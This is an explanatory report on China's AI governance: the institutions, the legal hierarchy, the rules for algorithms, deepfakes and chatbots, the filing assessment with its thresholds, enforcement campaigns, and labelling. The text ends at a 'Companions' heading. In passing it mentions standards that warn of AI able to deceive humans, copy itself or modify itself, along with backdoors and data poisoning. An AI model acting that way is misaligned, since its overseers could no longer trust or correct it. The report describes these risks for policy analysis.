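# China's AI governance and its leaders' engagement with AI safety

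## Who makes AI policy in China

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through binding rules that each cover one kind of product, along with many technical standards and policy plans. It has no general AI law. The first of these rules dates from 2021, and the officials who wrote the early ones worried mostly about how recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots might affect public opinion. China's leaders have since begun to say that people must keep AI under control. When Xi Jinping, head of the Communist Party and of the state, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think, according to the state television programme *焦点访谈｜从这场大会，读懂人工智能“时代之问”的中国答案* (CCTV, 2026). How much such a remark matters depends on what the officials below Xi do with it, including whether they turn it into a binding document.

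### Party and state

Two hierarchies run China, the state and the Communist Party, and the Party stands above the state. The state has a cabinet, the State Council, with the ministries under it, and a legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The Party has a Central Committee of about 200 full members, which elects the Politburo, a body of about two dozen. Seven Politburo members form its Standing Committee, the highest body in the system. The Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, a guide to the leadership, lists three senior state officials among the seven: the premier, the executive vice premier and the chairman of the NPC's standing committee. Article 3 of the NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) also places legislation under the Party's leadership.

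The Party's commissions sit between the Politburo and the ministries. They are committees of senior leaders, and each steers one policy area across every ministry that touches it. The important one for AI rules is the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which covers internet censorship, propaganda, security and technology, according to the Asia Society. Xi founded it in 2014 as a less formal "leading group" and chaired it until 2023, when he reportedly gave the chair to his chief of staff, Cai Qi. The public learned of that change from three unnamed officials cited in the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say*. As of August 2022, nobody had reported a meeting of the commission, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a study by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

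The leadership sets a priority, the State Council turns it into a plan, and ministries turn the plan into programmes, rules and standards for companies. After the State Council issued the national AI plan in July 2017, the industry ministry published a three-year action plan by the following January. It set measurable targets up to 2020 and was one of several documents that added detail to the State Council's plan, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) explains. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, finds that ministries, the internet regulator and the planning commission have issued almost all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval and seldom deal with the details. Sheehan also warns that outsiders can barely see the bureaucracy's internal disputes over authority, and that parts of his map of it are informed speculation.

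### The regulator and the ministries

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator. It has written most of the binding AI rules and runs the filing system, under which providers register an algorithm or a generative AI service and submit safety documents. It grew out of the Party's propaganda apparatus in 2011. Since 2018, the State Council has described it as one institution with two names, the CAC for state business and the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission for Party business. This dual role gives it close access to the top leadership but also makes it less open than an ordinary ministry. DigiChina found that, as of 2022, it published neither a budget nor the annual report on open government required of administrative agencies. When it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion that year, it withheld the full decision on national security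 grounds, so other companies had to guess at the legal reasoning.

Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, which works under CAC guidance. TC260 recently set up a working group for AI alone, and Sheehan expects the group to become central to how the state understands the risks of the most capable models.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has the least visible role. Before 2023 its main involvement in AI was planning computing infrastructure. According to Sheehan, the top leadership became alarmed at the gap with the United States after ChatGPT appeared, and asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody published the assignment, and it is unclear how the coordination works or how well. The only public sign of it is that the NDRC has been the second-listed signatory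 on key regulations since mid-2023. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview, instead assigns the central coordinating role to the CAC and mentions the NDRC only for infrastructure. The two accounts are compatible if the CAC coordinates the enforcement of rules and the NDRC coordinates policy as a whole, which would roughly fit their other duties. The NDRC also leads "AI Plus", the State Council's 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported that NDRC officials said in November 2026 they would deepen the programme through 2030.

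The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in industry. It also co-signs the CAC's rules, and its subordinate institutes write industry standards and test products. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) used to have more influence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was responsible for carrying out the 2017 plan, when the CAC played only a marginal part. In 2023 the Party revived a Central Science and Technology Commission and made MOST its office, and the ministry turned towards advising the leadership on long-term strategy. MOST had led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT took the lead on the final regulation.

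Several other bodies also have a role in AI policy. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles standardisation and polices misleading claims about AI products. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), its officials said in November 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The Ministry of Public Security pursues AI-enabled fraud and other crime, and the Foreign Ministry conducts AI diplomacy.

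Only the NPC and its Standing Committee can pass laws. The Standing Committee normally debates a bill at three meetings before it votes, and it publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment unless its leaders decide otherwise. Its only notable action on AI so far was to amend the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI.

### What each kind of document can do

Chinese officials use six kinds of document to govern AI. Here they are in descending order of legal force.

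| Document | Who issues it | Example in AI | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Any kind; only a law can restrict personal freedom |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network data regulation, which covers AI training data | Any kind short of restricting personal freedom |
| Departmental measures | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Generative AI measures of 2023 | Those that a higher law or regulation already provides; otherwise only warnings, public criticism and capped fines |
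| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authority | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI content | None of its own, though companies must comply |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authority | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | None |
| Guidance document | TC260, ministries or the State Council | AI Safety Governance Framework | None |

The Legislation Law sets the ranking of the top three, and the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets the limits on penalties. Under Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law, nothing below the level of formal rules can create a penalty. Standards are not part of this ranking. The National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), the Standardization Law, requires companies to follow mandatory standards and encourages them to adopt recommended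 ones. A company that breaks a mandatory standard can be punished only under a law or a set of measures that requires compliance.

Most AI rules are issued by departments, at the third level of the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can require. A department may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The CAC's measures on generative AI therefore rely on three older laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A much heavier obligation, such as requiring a licence to train the most powerful models, would probably need new authority from a higher level. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law provides some of that authority. Article 20 commits the state to risk prevention and security supervision for AI, though it contains no detailed duties. The Legal 500 interprets it as a legislative basis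 for later AI rules.

It used to be unclear whether the CAC could issue binding measures. State Council agencies issue departmental rules, but the State Council had formally listed the CAC under the Party's Central Committee. In 2022, DigiChina raised the possibility that the CAC's rules were a weaker kind of document. The 2023 revision of the Legislation Law then allowed more bodies to make rules, a change that NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) highlighted in the draft. The final text adds "bodies prescribed by law", which probably includes the CAC, since three statutes give it powers by name or by a close equivalent.

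Lower-ranking policy documents have more influence than their formal status suggests. Recommended standards carry no penalties, but regulators often consult them when judging whether a company has complied, so ignoring one is risky. State Council plans also carry no penalties, yet whole ministries reorganise their work around them.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", and translators do not always choose between them consistently. The law firm HSF Kramer, in its survey of Chinese AI policy, lists the same TC260 document as a framework for "AI Safety Governance" and, further down, as the "AI Security Governance Framework".

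The CAC's term "content security" uses *anquan* in the security sense, meaning that a chatbot must not produce material that upsets the existing controls on online speech. The ethics review rules for AI research contain an example of the safety sense. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, they cover highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety risks or threats to personal health, where the concern is that the machine may fail and hurt somebody. An official text on AI *anquan* can mean either of these, protection against hackers, or all three. How often Chinese leaders use the word is therefore poor evidence of whether they fear a catastrophe.

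Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. For most of the past five years, the CAC concentrated on the political risks of content. Sheehan finds that in roughly the last two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have widened their attention to include cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction), and that TC260 has added loss of human control to its list of risks.

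### The 2017 plan

China's current AI policy starts with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on 20 July 2017. The plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is mainly an industrial one, with targets for three stages. By 2020, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some Chinese technologies were to lead the world, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan and related industries above 10 trillion.

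The plan also set goals for regulation at each stage: initial ethical norms and regulations "in some areas" by 2020; a first system of AI laws and ethical norms, along with the ability to assess and control AI's *anquan*, by 2025; and a more complete system by 2030. A later chapter calls for accountability for those who design AI systems, supervision of the whole process from algorithm design to use, and research on civil and criminal liability. The plan puts employment first among the near-term risks and social ethics first among the long-term ones. It also names "robot alienation" as a problem for international study. This obscure phrase is perhaps the closest anyone in the State Council came in 2017 to the idea of machines beyond human control.

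Official figures put the industrial side ahead of schedule. CCTV reported in July 2026 that the core industries of the "intelligent economy" had passed 1 trillion yuan, four years early, though that category may be broader than the one in the plan. Progress on the legal side is harder to judge. By 2025 China had binding rules on several kinds of AI and a code of ethics from 2021, and together these are arguably the "initial" system that the State Council had in mind. China still had no national AI law in November 2026.

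### Development and security

The State Council was already pairing development with security in 2017, and officials have since adopted the formula that the two deserve equal weight. The word for security is again *anquan*. State television repeats the formula, and CMS finds the same balance in the Cybersecurity Law. The formula is not much use for making decisions, because it doesn't establish which aim should give way when they conflict.

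From 2020 to 2022 the leadership cracked down on technology companies, but after ChatGPT's release it shifted towards growth. The changes of 2023 were consistent with that shift. The NDRC gained its coordinating role, and a new National Data Administration under it took over some of the CAC's power over data, with a mandate to put data to economic use. The CAC kept issuing rules throughout, but the leadership had given the NDRC, whose main business is growth, a say in them.

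The NDRC presented the two aims together at its press conference on 3 November 2026. Officials promised wider use of AI across industry. One of them, Wang Ruomeng, also promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, on laws to secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the business news outlet Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

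Between 2021 and that November, Chinese officials, companies and scientists were active in nine areas that bear on AI safety.

| Area | Main dates |
|---|---|
| Rules for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots | The CAC and partner ministries issue them in December 2021, November 2022 and July 2023 |
| Rules on labels, research ethics, companions and agents | Labelling starts in September 2025, ethics review in March 2026, companion rules in July 2026; agents follow during 2026 |
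| National AI law | Enters the State Council's work plan in 2023; the NDRC promises faster work in November 2026 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 publishes version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025 |
| Engineers in the leadership | The current Politburo takes office in October 2022 |
| Safety institutes and developers | The China AI Safety and Development Association launches in Paris in February 2025 |
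| Scientists' dialogues | The International Dialogues on AI Safety begin in October 2023 |
| Shanghai conference | China proposes a world AI organisation in July 2025; governments sign its founding agreement in July 2026 |
| Talks with the United States | The two governments meet on AI in 2024; after a summit in May 2026 they announce a new dialogue |

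## The rules for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots

The CAC's first three binding AI rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and each later rule reuses a good deal from the earlier ones. Chatbot companies, for example, file their products through a system the CAC first built for the algorithms behind news feeds and video apps, and the requirement to file still depends on whether the service could sway public opinion.

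### Recommendation algorithms

A recommendation algorithm picks the posts, videos, products or jobs that a person sees in an app. China's rule on these algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, and Toner, Creemers and Webster translated it as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The drafters didn't say which problems prompted the rule, but the practices they banned make this fairly clear. Companies may not build algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending, inflate likes with fake accounts, rig the lists of trending topics, or use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Article 20 protects the pay, hours and rest of workers who get their tasks from an algorithm, such as delivery couriers.

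The regulation covers public opinion as well as these ordinary consumer and labour complaints. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and display matching content on front pages, in trending searches and in pop-up windows. They may carry news only from outlets on the state's approved list.

The rules cover any online service in mainland China that uses algorithms to personalise, rank, filter or dispatch, or to generate content. The CAC had therefore claimed authority over generated content eleven months before ChatGPT came out. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is at work and explain its basic principles. Users can switch off personalised recommendations or delete the tags that a company has attached to them. The final text dropped a draft ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", according to Webster's summary of the changes.

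If a company fails to file its algorithm, hides the option to turn off recommendations or designs its service to be addictive, regulators first issue a warning and set a deadline for fixing the problem. If the company refuses to comply, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,400 to US$14,000). The fine is trivial for a large platform, but a suspension would seriously hurt a news app because it could not post anything new. Regulators must use other laws and rules to punish breaches of the articles on values, minors, workers and prices.

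### Deepfakes

"Deep synthesis" is the CAC's term for technology that generates or alters text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. Public use of it had grown for several years without close supervision, according to Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), a law firm's note on the rule. The CAC published a draft in January 2022. The final text is dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, but Article 17 already covers "smart dialogue" and "smart writing". The rule took effect on 10 January 2023, and its full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

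The main duty is labelling. Providers must attach a technical mark to everything their users generate or edit, without interfering with use. They must also add a conspicuous label to any content that could mislead the public, including chatbot text, cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may remove or hide the labels.

Providers must also verify each user's real identity, review what users type and what the system produces, keep logs, and publicly correct rumours that people spread with their tools. People whose faces or voices are used have weaker protection. A provider must prompt the user to notify them and get their separate consent, but it need not check that the user has done so.

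The rule also gives duties to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying models or tools, and to app stores. Technical supporters must file and manage their training data. App stores must check a product's security assessment and filing, and must refuse or remove products that break the rules. This lets the CAC enforce the rules on thousands of small developers through a handful of large companies. The rule has no fines of its own, so regulators punish violations under existing laws, more heavily where the consequences are serious. They can also order a risky service to stop registering users.

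### Chatbots: the draft and the final text

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, during the boom in investment and popularity that followed ChatGPT, as Ye reported in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* (2023). The CAC and six other bodies issued the final version on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). It took effect on 15 August and still has "interim" in its title. The final version (AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023) differs a lot from the draft (Huang, Toner and colleagues' *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023).

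| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
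| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Illegal output | Providers retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' identity | Real names required | No such article |
| Profiling of users from what they type | Banned | No such article, though providers may not collect unnecessary personal information |
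| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in grave cases | None of its own; warnings, suspension and penalties under other laws |

The change to the draft's requirement for "true and accurate" output mattered more than the removal of the real-name article. Language models regularly make things up, so no developer could have promised such output, and a strict reading of the draft might have kept every chatbot off the market. Removing the real-name article changed little because the deep synthesis rule already requires identity checks and covers chatbots. The final text is stricter than the draft in places. It adds harm to "the nation's image" to the list of banned content, and Article 20 lets the authorities take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking them.

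Companies and legal experts pressed for changes during the comment period, which closed on 10 May. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, had to infer these requests from public statements, so it is hard to tell which critic prompted which amendment. The consultancy PwC (2023) describes the final text as a response to feedback from different stakeholders and a sign of official support for innovation. Some of the pressure probably came from within the government. The CAC had drafted the April version, and by July the growth-minded NDRC was among the co-signatories. Article 3 of the final text adds the usual formula on development and security and a promise of "tolerant and cautious" regulation, neither of which was in the draft.

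The change most relevant to frontier AI risk is in Article 2 of the Measures, which exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as excluding both research and internal applications. It is unclear whether the draft covered pure research. In the English translation it did, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only those who develop or use such products in order to serve the public. The final text removed this ambiguity in the companies' favour.

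A company can therefore train a model of any size, test it and use it internally without filing anything. That makes sense if the aim is to control content, because text that no outsider reads cannot sway public opinion. It makes much less sense if the aim is to prevent loss of control or theft, which could both happen before a model is released. The Measures also have no article on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

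### How a company files

Under the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, filing is close to a simple notification. A company reports its algorithm within ten working days after it starts the service. If the papers are complete, the CAC must grant the filing within 30 working days and publish a number. Article 17 of the generative AI measures applies this procedure and adds a security assessment. Unlike the draft, the final text does not explicitly require the assessment before launch. In practice, a company can hardly launch without one, since app stores have to check for it and the CAC acts against products that lack it.

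A company with its own model must file it with the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) through the local CAC office. A company whose app only calls a model that somebody else has already filed just needs to register with the local office, as the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) explains.

A start-up in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, that has trained its own general-purpose chatbot and wants to offer it to the public would need the first route. Most of the work is in the security assessment, for which TC260 wrote the criteria. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the committee's early 2024 document, TC260-003, as the standard for the assessment in Article 17. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) contains the text. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025,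 replaced TC260-003 on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation of the new standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The main numbers are the same in both documents.

The start-up's staff begin by checking a random sample of training data from every source, whether a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, before they collect from it, and another sample afterwards. If more than 5% of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", they must drop that source. They then check the training data as a whole, write banks of test questions and put them to the chatbot.

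| What the company checks | Minimum size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal and unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, by hand and again by software | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
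| Questions to refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 from a separate bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose the start-up's reviewers find a listed risk in 62 of the 1,000 answers. The other 938 (93.8%) are clean, so the chatbot passes the manual check, and suppose it passes the software check with a similar figure. It also refuses 288 (96%) of the 300 questions that it should refuse, and the minimum is 285. But it refuses 21 (7%) of the 300 harmless questions, and the limit is 15 (5%). Under the 2025 standard, one missed threshold makes the whole assessment of the model's output non-compliant. The engineers have to make the chatbot refuse less often and then run both sets of questions again, because the change may bring it below 95% on the questions that it should refuse.

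The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, before filtering removes the worst of it, so it is less lax than it looks next to the others. A bigger weakness is that the company writes the questions and marks the answers itself, unless it chooses to hire an outside assessor. The samples are also small enough for luck to matter. A chatbot that would refuse only 94% of all the questions it should refuse ought to fail, but it would still reach the pass mark of 285 out of 300 in more than a quarter of tests.

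Under TC260-003, the start-up then writes a report that marks each clause as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. If the report is prepared in-house, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side all sign it. Failing a clause does not necessarily mean the application will be rejected. The report then concludes that the company "partially" meets the requirements, and the company has to explain the gap and how it plans to close it.

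The algorithm filing also requires the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text the company intends to publish. The start-up applies to the CAC's Zhejiang office. Regional offices handle applicants and often coach them. The Beijing office gives companies one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The national CAC completes the filing and announces it.

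It is hard to tell from the rules how closely officials examine a model before they approve it. The national standard is meant partly as a reference for regulators, so they could repeat the company's tests. Under Article 19 of the Measures, they can also require the company to give technical help and to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work.

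Once the start-up has a filing number, it displays the number and the model's name in a prominent place or on the product page, passes the app stores' checks and launches. It must then update its library of banned keywords every week and its question banks every month, and repeat the assessment after any important update to the model. It must also suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company set its own.

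### The 31 risks

Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
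| Other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy | 20 |
| Services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Nearly all of these concern the content of an answer or a piece of training data. A few, such as monopolistic behaviour, concern how the company acts, and the last two concern reliability. None concerns a dangerous capability. The tests have some relevance to misuse, since instructions for a bomb would presumably count as promoting terrorism or endangering health. But reviewers who read 1,000 answers for forbidden material will not learn whether the model can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen.

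TC260 did raise such dangers in 2024 in TC260-003, which tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use for malware or for biological or chemical weapons. But this sentence is in Chapter 4, and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so no company had to report on it. The national standard of 2025 omits the sentence, so the most detailed safety tests in China's filing system still don't cover frontier AI risk. TC260 had not necessarily lost interest, since it had published a separate AI Safety Governance Framework in the meantime.

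The 2025 standard adds some technical security requirements. Companies must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and follow new rules for models that run on a phone or other device. It also drops two clauses from 2024, one that restricted companies to building on filed foundation models and one that required them to assess their chip supply chain.

### Filings and enforcement

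The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered by 31 October 2026. Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which also implies that only 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024. Registrations are growing faster than filings, as one would expect when more companies build on existing models than train their own. Foreign companies file too. A headline linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's generative AI service had completed filing for use on tablets and laptops. The CAC's announcements cover only completed filings, so they don't show how many applications it rejects.

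The CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026. The first phase targeted failures to file or register, weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning" (planting bad material in training data). By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, removed over 6 million items and taken down nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The Zhejiang office had companies fix their content review and retest their models.

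In about three months, officials acted against 14,000 products, nearly nine times as many as had filed or registered. By the end of June, 988 services had filed and 598 apps had registered, 1,586 in all, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Many of the 14,000 were probably small agents or websites that broke a rule other than the filing requirement, and Xinhua gives no separate count of unfiled products or of fines. Still, a great deal of AI in China seems to reach the public without any assessment.

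The second phase targeted content. By 2 September officials had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published cases, none of which involved a dangerous capability, included vulgar AI remakes of *Journey to the West*, fake footage of disasters, face-swapped celebrities, violent cartoons aimed at children, and chatbot apps with pornographic characters. Companies that refused to correct their products faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

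### Censorship, and what else the system might do

Critics could object that these rules are censorship under another name, and TC260's companion standard on training data supports that objection. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the draft standard's idea of safety includes physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule".

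The main standard requires a company to keep a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, but the library has to cover only the first two groups of risks, with at least 200 words for each risk under socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The questions that a chatbot must refuse also have to cover only those two groups. A chatbot can't refuse everything political, because the questions that it must answer include ones on China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". It has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which goes further than requiring a company to delete posts.

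But the 31 risks go beyond censorship. The first group itself includes terrorism, and the 23 risks outside it include privacy, discrimination and copyright, which worry regulators in many countries.

Whatever its original purpose, the filing system gives regulators expertise and access to models. Officials have processed more than a thousand filings, and they have a legal right to ask how a model works and what went into it. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so engineers and officials have had to agree on how to test a model and what counts as a failure. If the leadership wanted to test whether models would help with biological weapons, TC260 could add those tests to the existing assessment, and the CAC could enforce them through the same reports and app-store checks.

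This reply is right about the machinery but probably overstates the expertise. Testing what a model can do with tools and several days to work requires specialists and a lot of computing power, and it is a very different skill from spotting a forbidden sentence. The legal access is also limited, because the Measures do not cover models that a company keeps to itself. CSET even doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the present standard, given the intense competition among Chinese developers and how fast they release new models. Still, there are small signs of wider use. Xinhua's list of steps that companies took during the 2026 campaign includes work by the developer MiniMax to detect and block people who use its AI to write viruses and phishing software.

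## Newer rules on labels, companions, agents and research

In the filing tests, reviewers judge a chatbot by its answers to separate questions. Since 2025, Chinese regulators have also dealt with what happens to AI content after people share it, how a chatbot affects someone who confides in it for months, and what AI agents do on their own. Chen (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, describes the first part of this change as a move from regulating data and algorithms to regulating content, and then to regulating the relationship between people and machines. Chen argues that the messages in a conversation can each be acceptable but together amount to emotional manipulation. Regulators therefore have to examine how a company designed its product and what it intended the product to do.

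### Labels

The CAC and three other bodies issued measures on labelling AI content in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September (AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). They target deception. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an unlabelled AI video of his "new Maybach". He actually owns a van worth less than a tenth as much, but "old friends" started phoning to ask for loans.

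The deep synthesis rule already required a hidden label on all AI content and a visible one on anything that could mislead people, but it left most of the details open. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specified them. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a translation of the standard, gives the minimum labeling requirements for each type of content.

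| Content | Visible label |
|---|---|
| Text | "AI" with "generated" or "synthesised", or a superscript "AI", at the beginning, middle or end |
| Image | The same words at an edge or corner, at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side |
| Video | The same words and minimum height in the opening frame, for at least two seconds |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |
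| Chat window | A notice that stays on the screen |

On a video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, for example, the lettering must be at least 54 pixels tall.

The hidden label is a short record in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture, song or document. It contains the provider's name or code and a number unique to that item. A platform that later publishes the file adds its own name and number. Providers can also choose to build a digital watermark into the content itself, which is harder to lose by accident.

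App stores must check a provider's labelling documents before they list its app, and users must declare any AI content they post. Platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, must check each upload for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user has declared the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If the only evidence comes from their own detection software, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content. The measures also extend the ban on removing labels to anyone who supplies tools for removing them.

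Article 9 makes a large exception by letting a provider supply content without the visible label if the user asks, as long as the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. The hidden label must stay, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Zilan Qian's study of the first ten months of enforcement.

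The measures contain no penalties of their own, so regulators punish companies under other laws and rules. In April 2026 the CAC announced action against three apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for violating rules that included the Cybersecurity Law and the generative AI measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Regulators interviewed and warned the companies and ordered them to fix the problem. Officials also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Neither report mentions a fine. A large company that ignored the rules could therefore expect embarrassment and close supervision at first, and serious losses only if it kept refusing to comply.

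The biggest providers attach labels. Xinhua reported that in the first four months, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and other major services labelled more than 150 billion items, and social media platforms put on-screen notices on more than 220 million. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that hidden labels had helped cut the time to trace responsibility in one cross-border fake news case from an average of 72 hours to 12. But these are official counts and a single case, and they don't measure how much AI content still circulates without a label.

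There is probably a lot of unlabeled AI content. In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes this as the first major enforcement action disclosed under the rules. Six platforms then added labels to more than 600,000 short videos in about a month, though some of these labels marked staged or dramatised scenes (MLex, *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown*, 2026). People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. In early June, Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, two of the largest platforms.

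A screenshot or a change of file format can strip out the metadata, and the platform then has to rely on detection software and human reviewers. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. The software also mistakes human work for AI output, and some artists now livestream their work to prove they made it by hand. No binding standard specifies how accurate a platform's detection must be.

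Commercial interests also weaken the labelling rules. ByteDance's Dreamina gives paying customers output without the visible mark, and the company's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, leaves the mark off by default. People in China can reach that service through a VPN. Xinhua reporters found label-removal tools on sale for as little as 9.9 yuan (about US$1.40). The rules probably work best on people who have no strong wish to deceive, like Wang with his Maybach. They are much weaker against organised fraud, although officials cite fraud as a reason for them.

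### Companions

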